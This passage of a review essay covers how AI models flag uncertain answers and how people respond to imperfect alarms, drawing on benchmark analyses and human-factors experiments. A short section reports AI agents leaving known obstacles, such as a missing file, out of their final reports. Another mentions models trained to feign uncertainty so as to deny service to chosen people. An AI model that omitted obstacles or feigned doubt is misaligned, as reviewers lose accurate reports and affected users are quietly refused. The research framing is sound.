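Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models guess partly because most tests reward guessing. A typical benchmark gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 30% chance of being right therefore earns 0.3 points on average, while abstaining earns none, so guessing scores better whenever it has any chance of being right. Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks the team examined gave no credit for abstaining. Artificial Analysis (2025) made the same criticism when it launched its own test. At the time, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one on that test.

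OpenAI published an example alongside the paper by Kalai and colleagues. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, its model o4-mini abstained on 1%, got 24% right and 75% wrong. The newer GPT-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52%, got 22% right and 26% wrong. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, though it made almost three times as many errors.

Kalai and colleagues propose that tests announce a confidence target *t* and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer, so that answering raises the expected score only when the model is more than *t* sure. The *AA-Omniscience* index deducts one point for a wrong answer, which corresponds to a target of 50%. The reviewer in the running example, for whom a missed error was nine times as bad as a needless check, would want a target of 90%. A model that performed perfectly by the index's rules would fail to flag many answers that this reviewer should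 check, including some with a 40% chance of being wrong. A developer who tunes a model to do well on the index is therefore treating a missed error as no worse than a needless check, and the customer may weigh the two very differently.

### Measuring needless abstention

*AbstentionBench* tests whether models abstain on questions that have no good answer because they rest on a false premise, leave out necessary information or concern something nobody knows. It combines 20 datasets and mainly measures recall, the share of such questions on which the model abstains. Among the 20 models tested in 2025, larger ones did little better than smaller ones, and extra training in step-by-step reasoning reduced abstention by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science. Those models are now old, so the direction of the effect is more informative than the exact figures.

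Recall measures how often a model abstains when it should, so a model that refused every question would score perfectly. Abstaining on an unanswerable question is always justified, so finding needless abstentions requires questions that have answers and a second run in which the model must answer. The experiment that removed the "Unknown" option did this, and only about a third of the abstentions had prevented an error.

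The SimpleQA figures allow a rougher estimate. If GPT-5-thinking-mini, forced to answer every question, would have matched o4-mini's 24% of right answers, then only 2 of its 52 abstentions per 100 questions were needless, and their precision was 0.96. If it would have got 30% right, 8 were needless and precision was 0.85. These figures are high partly because the questions are hard, and even a model that abstained at random would have a precision of 0.70 or more. If the model kept the same hit rate and false alarm rate in work where only 10% of answers are wrong, precision would fall to 0.47 under the first assumption and 0.21 under the second. The two assumptions differ by only six right answers per 100 questions, and the published results don't show which is closer to the truth.

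Comparing abstentions with forced answers can also expose abuse. Rabanser shows that a provider could deny some people a service by training a model to appear uncertain about chosen cases, while keeping its overall accuracy high. His defence includes a calibration audit, because a model trained this way will be right more often on those cases than its stated confidence implies.

### Errors the model repeats every time

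The Curie sentence shows that doubt scores based on agreement miss an error that the model repeats in every sample. Suppose a developer samples ten more answers. If seven contradict the claim about 1901, the claim gets a doubt score of 0.7 and the reviewer sees a flag. If all ten repeat it, the score is 0, the same as for "Polish physicist", and any threshold low enough to flag the wrong year would flag every other claim too.

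A probe can acquire this weakness in training. *SpanUQ* trained its probe to predict the share of samples that fail to support a claim. If every sample supports a false claim, the claim is labeled as having zero uncertainty, and the probe learns to treat it as certain. The area under the probe's ROC curve was between 0.908 and 0.944 on five models. Because the labels came from sampling, these figures mainly show how well the probe reproduces the sampling result with a fraction of the computation, and show less about how well it separates true claims from false ones. The same limit applies to Liu and Cohan's measure of confidence.

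Other methods can catch some repeated errors. Some fact-checking systems break an answer into separate claims and look each one up in an outside source, so they don't depend on the model's consistency, but they need a source that covers the subject. A probe trained on verified truth might also find signs of error in the activations that never show up as disagreement, though people would have to label many answers as true or false to train it.

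### Agents that leave out obstacles

When an AI agent carries out a long task, the reviewer often sees only its final report, so the agent needs to flag problems there. For example, if an agent reconciling 200 invoices cannot open one of the files, it needs to mention that in the report.

In two tests, OpenAI's newest models failed more often than their predecessor to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) discusses this behaviour on a page headed "Blocker Deception". Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, notes that the card describes the omitted obstacles as known, and that the models performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most other alignment tests.

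An agent that has already run into a missing file does not need a better doubt score to detect the problem. It fails later, when it leaves the problem out of its report. Instructions may be enough to correct this, and OpenAI says that the instructions it added to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce such omissions. However, an agent told to mention every difficulty may bury the missing file among a dozen trivial ones, and a count of omissions would not reveal this.

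### Flag rates and precision within reach

The table converts measured sensitivities (d′) into the figures a reviewer would see if 10% of the items were wrong. For two bell curves of equal width, d′ is √2 times the normal deviate of the area under the ROC curve. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) reported an average area of 0.79 across 30 combinations of models and tasks, which gives a d′ of about 1.1. The lowest and highest *SpanUQ* results give about 1.9 and 2.2. In the table, an item is a whole answer for semantic entropy and a single claim for *SpanUQ*.

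| Doubt score | Flag rate and precision when half the errors carry a flag | Flag rate and precision when 80% of errors carry a flag |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy (area 0.79) | 16%, 0.30 | 42%, 0.19 |
| *SpanUQ*, lowest result (0.908) | 8%, 0.65 | 21%, 0.37 |
| *SpanUQ*, highest result (0.944) | 6%, 0.82 | 15%, 0.53 |

A developer who uses semantic entropy to flag 80% of errors must ask the reviewer to check 42% of the answers, and about 80% of those answers will be correct. With the best *SpanUQ* result, the reviewer would check only 15% of claims, and slightly more than half of those would be wrong.

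The *SpanUQ* rows are optimistic because they include only errors on which samples disagree. Suppose, as before, that the model repeats 30 of every 100 errors in every sample. At the setting meant to flag 80% of errors, the best probe would then flag only 58%, and its precision would fall from 0.53 to 0.45. To flag 80% of errors again, it would have to flag about 39% of correct claims, up from 8%.

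## Laboratory experiments on false alarms and missed events

When semantic entropy flags 80% of a model's errors, about four in five flags are false alarms. The flags help catch errors only if the reviewer keeps checking them. To study whether people keep checking, psychologists have mainly used alarms. They give people a faulty warning system, control how often it sounds without a fault and how often it stays silent during one, and measure how people respond.

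Researchers disagree about whether false alarms lower only compliance and misses lower only reliance. If they do, a developer who moves the threshold exchanges one problem for the other. If false alarms also lower reliance, needless flags change how reviewers treat unflagged answers too.

### Drone pilots and unreliable gauges

Early evidence suggested that false alarms and misses have separate effects. Dixon and Wickens (2006), in *Automation reliability in unmanned aerial vehicle control*, ran two experiments with 32 and 24 participants, some of them licensed pilots. They flew a simulated drone, searched the ground for targets and watched gauges for system failures, with an aid that sounded an alarm when it detected a failure. According to Schuler, there were ten failures, and the faulty aids made either five false alarms or five misses, for an overall reliability of 67% (the share of all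 the aid's verdicts, both alarms and silences, that were right). Participants handled the failures worse when the aid gave false alarms, and did worse on their other tasks when it missed failures. Dixon and Wickens concluded that the two effects were "relatively independent".

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) note in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* that false alarms had also seemed to weaken reliance in earlier data, but the measures were too insensitive to establish this.

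In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) took a more direct measurement by tracking the gaze of 39 student pilots in a similar simulation. One group had no aid, one had a perfect aid, and two had aids that were 60% reliable. One of these imperfect aids made three false alarms and one miss, and the other made three misses and one false alarm.

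| | No aid | Perfect aid | Mostly false alarms | Mostly misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of time spent looking at the gauges in quiet periods | 13.0% | 5.7% | 11.3% | 18.6% |
| Delay before looking at the gauges in busy periods | 19 s | 4.5 s | 16 s | 4.0 s |
| Failures detected in busy periods | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |

The second row shows the cry-wolf effect, named after a 1984 book by the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz. After only a few false alarms, busy pilots took 16 seconds to look at the gauges when an alert sounded, almost as long as pilots without an alert took to notice a failure. Pilots whose aid mostly missed failures looked within 4 seconds. They trusted the alert, but spent more time watching the gauges between alerts than pilots with no aid.

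The first row may show a crossover. Pilots with the false-alarm aid watched the gauges twice as much as those with the perfect aid, although their aid missed only one failure. Wickens and colleagues suggest that the false alarms made the pilots distrust the aid in general. The one miss could also explain some of the extra watching, and each group had only about ten pilots.

To settle the matter, Dixon and colleagues then gave 32 students a joystick task that required constant attention and a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. A failure occurred on half of the 80 trials. One group had no aid, and another had a perfect aid. The third group's aid made 32 false alarms and no misses, and the fourth group's made 32 misses and no false alarms. Students knew which kind of mistake to expect, and the screen told them after each trial whether they had responded correctly. The false-alarm aid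 was correct 56% of the time when it gave an alarm and always correct when it was silent. These rates were reversed for the miss-prone aid.

The misses affected only reliance. Students closely watched the gauge and caught nearly all the failures that the aid missed, but they did somewhat worse on the joystick task. When this aid did sound, they responded to the failure in 0.37 seconds, about as fast as students with the perfect aid.

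False alarms affected how students responded both to alarms and to silence. They took 1.69 seconds to respond to a genuine alarm, compared with 0.41 seconds with the perfect aid. They agreed with 93% of genuine alarms and 35% of false ones, so they seem to have double-checked the gauge more often than they ignored the alarm. Their joystick performance also suffered before any alarm had sounded, when they could safely have left the gauge alone. They detected failures less accurately than students with no aid (d′ of 2.04 against 3.03).

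The students may instead have glanced at the gauge early to prepare for an alarm that was almost certain to come, since this aid sounded on 72 of the 80 trials. Dixon and colleagues doubted this explanation because students who had prepared should have responded faster, and these students responded more slowly.

Rice (2009), in *Examining single- and multiple process theories of trust in automation*, found crossover in both directions. Participants searched aerial photographs for weapons with an aid that was 55% to 100% reliable and prone to either false alarms or misses. False alarms reduced compliance a good deal and reliance slightly, while misses reduced reliance a good deal and compliance slightly. The main effects are therefore consistent across the experiments, but the results differ on whether crossover occurs in neither direction, one direction or both.

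### Imprecise alarms and trust in silence

Dixon and colleagues compared aids that often gave false alarms but never missed an event with aids that did the opposite, which may have made the contrast unusually obvious to participants. Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler (2014) avoided this by using cues that all gave some false alarms and missed some events.

Sixty students viewed blurred images of nine digits for two seconds each and said whether the digits included a 3. Half of the images contained one. Before each image, students saw either a red box labeled "target" or a green box labeled "no target". They earned lottery tickets for correct answers and learned after every trial whether they had been right.

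Each student worked with one of four cues. Two had the same precision (0.90) but different NPVs (0.75 and 0.95), so any difference in compliance between those groups would have to come from the reliability of the green box. The other two had the same NPV (0.90) but different precisions (0.75 and 0.95), to test whether false alarms affect reliance.

Students also did two blocks of 40 trials without cues, which gave the researchers a baseline for each group. From the hit rate *h* and the false alarm rate *f* they calculated a cutoff,

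*C* = −½ (*z*(*h*) + *z*(*f*)),

where *z* converts a rate into a position on the bell curve. A low *C* means that the student says "target" readily. Compliance is then the amount by which *C* falls after a red cue, compared with the unaided blocks, and reliance is the amount by which it rises after a green one. Comparing responses to red and green directly would show only that people treated them differently, and could not separate compliance from reliance.

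Compliance didn't differ significantly between the two NPV groups, but reliance depended on precision. When 95% of the red cues were right, students became less ready to report a target after a green cue. When 75% were right, their cutoff after a green cue did not differ significantly from their cutoff with no cue. Yet a green cue was right 90% of the time in both groups, and the less precise cue missed slightly fewer targets (about 8%, against 11%).

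Response times showed the same effect, but it was smaller. A green cue saved students 0.94 seconds with the precise cue and 0.42 seconds with the imprecise one, so reliance fell by about half on this measure. Students' ratings of their own confidence showed no effect of precision on reliance, so a questionnaire about confidence would not have revealed the change. The experiment had only 15 students in each group, too few to rule out a small effect of NPV on compliance.

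Students in all four groups did worse than if they had just copied the cue. Those with the weaker cues (d′ of 1.93) reached a d′ of 1.46 in the last block, barely above the 1.41 they had just reached unaided. Those with the stronger cues (d′ of 3.03) reached 2.33. By Meyer and Kuchar's formula, ideal use of the cues would have given a d′ of about 2.2 with the weaker cues and 3.1 with the stronger ones.

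If reviewers of AI output react in the same way, a model that flags too many right answers will also make them doubt the answers it leaves unflagged and spend effort checking them. In the running example with the threshold at 0.75, the model leaves 719 answers unflagged, and 23 of them are wrong. A reviewer who checks unflagged answers at random will find one error in about 31 checks. That is worthwhile only if a missed error is at least 30 times as bad as a needless check, and in the example it is nine times as bad.

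However, the same distrust also reduces over-reliance. Reviewers who make a few checks because of it would find some of the errors that a model repeats consistently and so never flags. The effect may be weaker with AI flags than in the experiment, where students saw an explicit "no target" cue and then learned whether it was right. An unflagged answer usually comes with no explicit cue and no later feedback.

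### Student pilots who did better with more false alarms

One experiment seems to favour a low threshold. Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, asked student pilots to keep a cursor inside a target while watching a traffic display for aircraft that would pass too close. An alert helped them find these conflicts. For the first 12 pilots, the alert made 10 false alarms and 10 misses for every 80 aircraft. For another 12, it made 16 false alarms and 4 misses.

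Pilots with the extra false alarms detected conflicts much more accurately, with a d′ of 3.38 against 1.89, and also did better at the cursor task. They showed a small cry-wolf effect, taking about a second longer to respond to conflicts when the cursor was easy to control.

The researchers could not fully explain why detection improved so much. The second alert was slightly more sensitive (a d′ of about 1.5, against 1.33), but that difference was far too small to account for the improvement. They suggest that slower responses helped, because a conflict becomes easier to judge as the aircraft draw closer. A reviewer checking an AI model's answer would not get this benefit from waiting, because the text stays the same. Differences between the pilots could also have contributed, since the two successive experiments used separate groups of 12.

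The four-to-one ratio also makes the second alert sound less precise than it was. Conflicts were so common that about 70% of its alarms were true, compared with 78% for the first alert. The second alert therefore missed far fewer conflicts and was only a little less precise. Wickens and Colcombe warn against extending the result to settings where real events are rare and precision falls well below 0.5. Most of the flag settings calculated earlier for semantic entropy and *SpanUQ* have a precision below 0.7, and several are below 0.5.

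They also tried an alert with a middle level for cases it could not classify clearly, similar to a graded uncertainty flag. Pilots gained no general benefit from it, and in the first experiment they controlled the cursor slightly worse with it.

### Recent tests with drones and road hazards

False alarms are usually easier to notice than misses, which might explain why they do wider damage. Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors* by making the two equally noticeable. In their simulation, 68 people monitored drones with a collision-avoidance aid. Compliance was higher with the miss-prone aid, and reliance was higher with the aid prone to false alarms. Trust fell by a similar amount with both.

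Separate effects would produce this pattern of compliance and reliance, but the pattern doesn't rule out a crossover. If misses reduce reliance by 30 points and false alarms reduce it by 10, reliance will still be higher with the aid prone to false alarms than with the one prone to misses, as Jackson and colleagues found. To detect the 10-point loss, an experimenter has to compare the aid prone to false alarms with one that makes none, or with no aid.

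In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, Song and Wolfe (2026) found that warnings did not help drivers once false alarms appeared. They showed licensed drivers short dashcam videos. In the first experiment, every video contained a hazard, and 46 drivers had to say whether it was on the left or the right. In one block, a beep warned them on 80% of the trials, between half a second before the hazard began and a tenth of a second after. Although the system missed one hazard in five, warnings at every timing sped up responses, the earliest by about 400 milliseconds.

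In the second experiment, half of the videos were harmless, so the beeps could be false alarms. The 48 drivers were in two groups. The system was right on 80% of trials for one group and on 50%, no better than chance, for the other. On videos with a hazard, the beeps made no significant difference to speed or accuracy in either group, and a Bayesian analysis favoured "no effect" over an effect by more than ten to one. The drivers in the 80% group therefore ignored a useful warning, while those in the 50% group lost nothing by ignoring beeps that carried no information.

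False alarms may be only part of the reason. Hazards were also half as common in the second experiment, so drivers had to decide whether a hazard existed before locating it. They were already about 93% accurate, which left little room for improvement, and they had no other task to distract them.

Song and Wolfe suggest that people may tolerate a certain number of false alarms in a session and then start ignoring the warnings. Their drivers received at least 20 false alarms, whereas participants in several driving-simulator studies where warnings still helped received 8 or fewer. But the student pilots with the four-to-one alert received 16 in each 14-minute condition, with four conditions to a session, and still benefited. If such a limit exists, it must depend on the task.

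### Why the results differ

The table compares the precision and NPV of the main aids, calculated from their published error counts where the researchers did not state them.

| Experiment and aid | Precision (PPV) | Reliability of silence (NPV) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dixon and colleagues, false alarms only | 0.56 | 1.00 | Slower response to alarms, less reliance on silence |
| Meyer and colleagues, less precise cue | 0.75 | 0.90 | Little or no reliance on silence |
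| Wickens and Colcombe, equal errors | 0.78 | 0.71 | Poorer detection and cursor control |
| Wickens and Colcombe, four false alarms per miss | 0.70 | Above 0.80 | Better detection and cursor control |
| Song and Wolfe, 80% group | 0.80 | 0.80 | No benefit from warnings |

Precision alone does not explain the results, since an alert with a precision of 0.70 helped pilots and one with 0.80 did not help drivers. The difference is probably due partly to what people had to do between alarms. The student pilots had a second task that suffered whenever they looked away from it, so they could concentrate on it better when the alert's silence was more reliable. Song and Wolfe's drivers were watching the road anyway, so they saved no effort when the alert was silent.

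Workload also affects how much harm a faulty aid does. In the eye-tracking study, pilots in every group detected all the failures that occurred in quiet periods, and the groups differed greatly only when the pilots were busy. Similarly, a run of needless flags may delay a reviewer's response to the next one mainly when the reviewer has a queue of documents.

The evidence on salience is mixed. Dixon and colleagues thought that people might notice false alarms more and come to see the aid as generally unreliable. Rice and McCarley (2011) supported this idea in *Effects of response bias and judgment framing on operator use of an automated aid*, where the asymmetry shrank once false alarms no longer appeared as explicit messages. But Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler still found an asymmetry when both cues were equally visible and every trial ended with feedback. They allow that people might pay more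 attention to mistaken alarms even when the display doesn't make them stand out.

They also propose that people fear overlooking a real problem more than acting needlessly. If so, reliance is fragile, and any loss of trust will make people start checking for themselves. Schuler cites an experiment by Gérard and Manzey (2010) in which compliance dropped by about 25% when precision fell from 0.90 to 0.70, and reliance dropped by about as much when NPV fell only from 0.98 to 0.93. People may have been responding to the relative increase in mistakes, which was similar in both cases. False alarms rose from 10% to 30% of alarms, and misses rose from 2% to 7% of silences. The results therefore don't necessarily show that people are much more sensitive to misses.

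If salience is the main explanation, unflagged errors will do little to reduce reviewers' reliance on an AI model, because reviewers seldom discover them. If fear of omission is the main explanation, one serious error in an unflagged answer could lead a reviewer to recheck everything, as Carla did. The laboratory experiments don't show which is more common at work, because their participants learned about misses that a reviewer might never discover.

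### Matching the precision of the alarm

When 70% of alarms are true, many people respond to about 70% of the alarms, a habit called probability matching. If they choose at random which alarms to answer, they will be right in only 58% of cases (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). If it is better to respond than not when an alarm is probably true, they should respond every time, which would make them right in 70% of cases.

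Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) described this behaviour in *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability*. According to Schuler, just under 10% of their participants instead took an all-or-nothing approach, ignoring alarms that were right 25% of the time and always following those that were right 75% of the time.

A reviewer who gets many needless flags would miss many errors by matching, which means checking flags only as often as they tend to be right. At a threshold of 0.75 in the running example, the model flags 281 answers, of which 77 (27%) are wrong. A reviewer who checks 27% of the flagged answers at random will find about 21 of those errors and miss the other 56, as well as the 23 errors the model didn't flag. If a miss counts as 9 and a needless check as 1, the total penalty rises from 408 when the reviewer checks every flag to about 770 with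 matching. It would be 900 with no flags at all, so matching loses nearly three quarters of the benefit of flagging.

Averages can suggest matching even when few individuals match. Schuler and Yang, in *Adapting to Imperfect Automation*, had 41 students steer a cursor while looking for human figures in photographs from a simulated drone. An aid announced "danger" or "safe" on each of 100 trials. It was right in 70% of its alarms and 84% of its all-clears. Students could switch to the photographs to check, but they had to leave the steering task to do so.

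Over the session, the share of alarms that students followed without checking rose from 29% to 54%, and the share of all-clears they accepted without checking rose from 44% to 65%. Both averages moved towards the aid's actual reliability, as they would if everyone were learning to match it. But by the last 25 trials, 31 of the 41 students followed either more than 90% or fewer than 10% of the alarms without checking. The two camps were almost equal in size. (The second camp may include students who checked the photographs each time as well as some who ignored the alarms.)

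An average response rate of 50% in a team of reviewers could therefore mean that each person checks half of the flagged answers, or that half of the team checks all of them and the other half checks none. About half of the flagged errors get through in both cases, but in the second they all get past the reviewers who check none. A manager can't tell the two cases apart from the average alone.

The students' behaviour also changed a good deal during a single session, and the largest shift towards following every alarm came in the third quarter. If the experiment had stopped after 25 trials, the students would have seemed cautious. Most of the alarm experiments lasted an hour or two, so they provide little evidence of what people do after months with the same system.

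### The 70% crossover and its limits

Wickens and Dixon (2007), in *The benefits of imperfect diagnostic automation*, tried to find how unreliable an aid can be before it is worse than none. They collected 35 data points from 20 studies and compared people's performance with and without an aid. According to Schuler, the benefit shrank as the aid's overall reliability fell, and below about 70% people did worse with the aid than without it. People tended to protect their other tasks, so performance suffered mainly on the task the aid was supposed to help.

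*Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, published in 2025, still cites a critical reliability range of 70–75%. Poor aids do harm partly because people don't abandon them. Wickens and Colcombe note that operators may keep depending on an aid that is less than about 75% reliable even when they would do better to ignore it.

Still, reliability accounted for only 41% of the variation in the results, so a particular aid could easily be useful below 70% reliability or harmful above it. The crossover point must also depend on how well people do unaided. Someone who is right 95% of the time has little to gain from an aid that is right 80% of the time, as Song and Wolfe's drivers may have shown.

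In his own synthesis, Schuler analyzed responses to alarms and silences separately. From more than 20,000 records, he found 22 studies in which people did two tasks at once with an imperfect aid. The share of alarms that people followed without checking rose by about 7 points for each 10-point rise in precision, and the share of silences they accepted without checking rose by about 9 points for each 10-point rise in negative predictive value (NPV). The difference between the two effects was not statistically significant. Where people could check, they went from mostly checking to mostly following the aid at a precision of about 70% for alarms and an NPV of about 60% for silences.

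These results confirm on a larger scale that people respond to both kinds of reliability. The models don't test for a crossover, because they relate compliance only to precision and reliance only to NPV. They also pool each study's participants, so the two groups that Schuler and Yang found would appear as a moderate average.

When errors are rare, a single figure for overall reliability is a poor measure of how well a model flags them, because it mostly counts correct answers that the model didn't flag. The next table gives this figure for the running example, in which 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong. The penalty is again 9 for a missed error and 1 for a needless check, assuming the reviewer checks every flag.

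| Threshold | Overall reliability | Errors not flagged | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 71% | 16 | 421 |
| 0.75 | 77% | 23 | 408 |
| 1.5 | 89% | 50 | 510 |
| 2.5 | 91% | 84 | 763 |
| No flags | 90% | 100 | 900 |

A developer who maximized overall reliability would set the threshold at 2.5 and miss 84 of the 100 errors. Turning the flags off would give 90% reliability, far above the supposed crossover, but wouldn't help the reviewer. The threshold with the lowest penalty has a reliability of only 77%.

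The 70% figure comes from experiments in which researchers made signals common. In several of those described here, about half of the trials contained one. An aid that catches 70% of signals and stays silent in 70% of the other cases is 70% reliable at any base rate, but the share of its alarms that are true depends on how common signals are. If half of the cases contain a signal, 70% of its alarms are true. If 10% do, about 21% are true, and if 1% do, about 2% are.

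## Laboratory experiments in which operators can check the alarm

A reviewer of AI output can usually check a flag by opening the contract, the scan or the cited source, whereas someone who gets a signal from a remote smoke detector can only obey it or ignore it. The option to check makes a low rate of obedience hard to interpret. A reviewer who acts on only 10% of flags without checking may be ignoring the other 90%, which lets most of the flagged errors through, or checking all of them, which catches almost every flagged error. An experiment can distinguish these cases only if participants can check and the researchers count how often they do.

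### A chemical plant with a check button

Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, ran four experiments on a simulated chemical plant, three of which let participants check the alarm. The 256 students solved subtraction problems to order chemicals while about six containers of finished product passed a control station each minute. A red light marked a container as faulty and a green light marked it as sound. Students could click to send the container for rework or let it pass. Each right decision earned 2 points and each wrong one lost 2, whether it was a missed fault or a needless rework.

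The red light came on for 80% of faulty containers and 40% of sound ones, the same hit rate and false alarm rate as in the table of 100 AI answers. The groups differed only in the share of faulty containers, which ranged from 5% to 81% and gave precisions (PPV) from 0.10 to 0.90. The 5% group faced the same odds as a reviewer of the better model in that example, which got 5% of its answers wrong. All the students first practised on 100 containers, with a buzzer after each mistake, and then saw a table of the alarm's true record, so they knew how unreliable it was.

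The table gives the most common response to a red light in three of the experiments.

| Faulty containers | PPV | NPV | No check possible | Check available | Check available, extra task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.10 | 0.98 | Ignore | Check | Ignore |
| 18% | 0.30 | 0.93 | Ignore | Check | Check |
| 33% | 0.50 | 0.86 | Evenly split | Check | Check |
| 54% | 0.70 | 0.72 | Act | Check | Act |
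| 81% | 0.90 | 0.41 | Act | Act | Act |

When students could not check the alarm, they acted on about 16% of red lights at a precision of 0.10 and on nearly all of them at 0.70 and above. These averages combine different strategies, as in other alarm studies. Of the 35 students whose alarms had a precision of 0.50 or less, 16 ignored at least 90% of the red lights, 16 acted on some of them, and three acted on nearly all. Even at a precision of 0.50, four of the 12 students ignored almost every red light.

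Ignoring these alarms was sensible under the experiment's rules, because both mistakes lost the same number of points and at least half of the alarms were false. Students with imprecise alarms also completed more orders. But most review work has different stakes. At the running example's nine-to-one ratio, acting on the alarm would be worthwhile at any precision above 0.10.

The next 80 students had a check button, which opened an image that always showed correctly whether the container was faulty. A check took about eight seconds, and the student couldn't work on orders during that time. With the button available, ignoring the red lights almost disappeared. Of the 32 students with the two least precise alarms, only two ignored more than half of the red lights in the second block, and nobody ignored 90%. At a precision of 0.90, students most often acted without checking, but most still checked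 some alarms.

The students with the check button made more correct decisions when the alarm was less precise. They were right on 98% of red lights at a precision of 0.10 and on 87% at 0.90, because they checked nearly all of the imprecise system's alarms but accepted some false ones from the precise system. Checking left less time for the other task. In the three groups with a precision of 0.50 or less, students completed about 61 orders in a block, compared with 75 when they had no check button.

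Making each check slower had little effect. In the third experiment, students had to inspect both temperature and pressure, which took about 14 seconds. They checked slightly fewer alarms, but the pattern across groups stayed the same. Only three of the 60 students ignored more than 80% of the red lights.

Extra work had a much larger effect. In the fourth experiment, 60 students had the eight-second check but also had to exchange coolant in a series of tanks by opening and closing valves in the right order. The 12 students whose alarm had a precision of 0.10 now ignored most alarms, and three of them ignored more than 90%. At 0.30, checking remained the most common response.

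In the running example, the flags have a precision of 0.27 at a threshold of 0.75. The plant results suggest that a busy reviewer might well keep checking such flags, but might stop if the model improved and precision fell to 0.10. However, those results come from groups of 12 students, whose checks took seconds and always showed whether the alarm was correct. A reviewer may need ten minutes to trace a claim to its source and still be unsure. The sessions were also too short to show fatigue over whole working days.

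### Checking more than the score justifies

Manzey and colleagues had expected students to check most at a precision of 0.50, where an alarm is least informative, and to stop checking at both extremes. An alarm with a precision of 0.10 is as informative as one with 0.90, because a student who picks the more likely answer without checking will be wrong 10% of the time in both cases. Students accepted a 10% risk of reworking a sound container, but not of letting a faulty one pass.

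The published scores allow a rough estimate of how many points the extra checks lost. Students without the check button earned about 112 points from orders in a 13-minute block, so an eight-second check took the time in which they could have earned about 1.1 points. At a precision of 0.10 or 0.90, a check turned a wrong decision into a right one in a tenth of cases, which was worth 0.4 points on average. Checking therefore lost points at both extremes, roughly broke even at 0.30 and 0.70, and was clearly worthwhile only at 0.50, where it gained 2 points.

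The researchers suggest that the students may have feared missing a fault more than the scoring justified, perhaps because they were playing the part of plant operators. The students may also have felt that a mistake is easier to excuse if they followed the system than if they overrode it. An employer might welcome the greater fear of missing a fault. By the same estimate, checking at a precision of 0.10 would have been worthwhile if a missed fault had lost the student about 11 points relative to a correct decision, instead of 4.

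### Small changes in the reliability of silence

Students could also check green lights. Those with the eight-second check and only one other task checked almost no green lights when 98% of them were right, but about 40% when 93% were right. By the estimate above, each of those checks gained them less than 0.3 points and lost them 1.1.

In the running example, with the threshold at 0.75, a reviewer who checked 40% of the unflagged answers would add about 290 checks to the 281 prompted by flags, and the added checks would find about nine errors. In the plant, a heavy workload largely stopped this extra checking. Students who had the extra task checked only about 9% of green lights at an NPV of 0.93.

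Gérard and Manzey (2010) used a similar plant simulation with the same range of PPV and NPV. Because the two papers come from one laboratory and use one task, their agreement is weaker support than agreement between independent studies would be. Schuler's pooled experiments are a broader test. In them, the share of alarms that people checked fell by about 5 percentage points for each 10-point rise in PPV, while the share of silences they checked fell by about 9 points for each 10-point rise in NPV. The difference between these two rates was only marginally significant (*p* = 0.08).

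The plant experiments showed no sign that false alarms make people rely less on the absence of an alarm. When students couldn't check the alarm, everyone in the three groups with an NPV of 0.86 or more took no action on green lights, however often the red lights were wrong. But only the share of faulty containers changed between groups, so those with the most false alarms also had the most reliable green lights. That reliability could easily have hidden any loss of trust caused by the false alarms.

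In *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications*, Wiczorek and Meyer varied the two kinds of reliability separately. The 72 students looked for a 3 among blurred digits with the help of a cue, as in the experiment by Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, but saw each image for only one second. They could then answer immediately, or lose 2 points and see the image for three more seconds. They gained 10 points for a right answer and lost 10 for a wrong one, so a second look was worthwhile if it raised the chance of being right by more than 10 percentage points.

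Half of the students read that they were screening for cancer with an alarm system, which showed red and green cues labelled "target" and "no target". The rest read that they were sorting two types of tissue with a decision aid, which showed cues in two shades of blue labelled "tissue A" and "tissue B". Both versions used the same images and points. When the system was prone to false alarms, students in the cancer version took a second look more often than any other group, after both kinds of cue. Students in the tissue version with the same false-alarm-prone system did so least often of any group.

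Wording alone therefore changed how much students checked, although the scoring gave them no reason to behave differently. The experiment weakly supports the idea that false alarms reduce trust in silence mainly when an omission seems dangerous. Each combination of cue and wording had only about 12 students, and the test for that pattern was not statistically significant. When both cues were right 80% of the time, students also took more second looks after "no target" than after "target", so some of their unease about silence did not come from false alarms.

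### Graded alarms

A low threshold causes more false alarms, and one proposed remedy is to grade alarms by how likely a fault is. The threshold stays low, but the alarm shows red for a likely fault and yellow for a possible one, in the hope that people will take red alarms seriously and still benefit from yellow ones.

Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, tested this with 44 students in the plant simulation, without a check button. For every 100 containers, 30 were faulty and each version of the alarm gave 68 alerts. In the plain version, all 68 were red and 43% were true. A second version had 16 red alarms (88% true) and 52 yellow warnings (29% true). A third divided the warnings into 18 amber ones (50% true) and 34 yellow ones (18% true).

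Students answered 38 of the 68 plain alarms. In each of the two graded versions, they answered all 16 red alarms. They answered 12 of the 52 warnings in the second version. In the third version, they answered 12 of the 18 amber warnings but only 1 of the 34 yellow ones.

These counts allow an estimate of the mistakes, assuming that students who couldn't check picked at random among alerts of the same colour. The last row of the table shows a hypothetical plain alarm with a stricter threshold, assuming that people answer every alarm. This alarm would sound only for the containers that got red or amber in the third version.

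| Alarm | Alerts answered | Faults missed | Needless repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red only | 38 of 68 | 14 | 22 |
| Red and yellow | 28 of 68 | 13 | 11 |
| Red, amber and yellow | 29 of 68 | 10 | 9 |
| Red only, stricter threshold | 34 of 34 | 7 | 11 |

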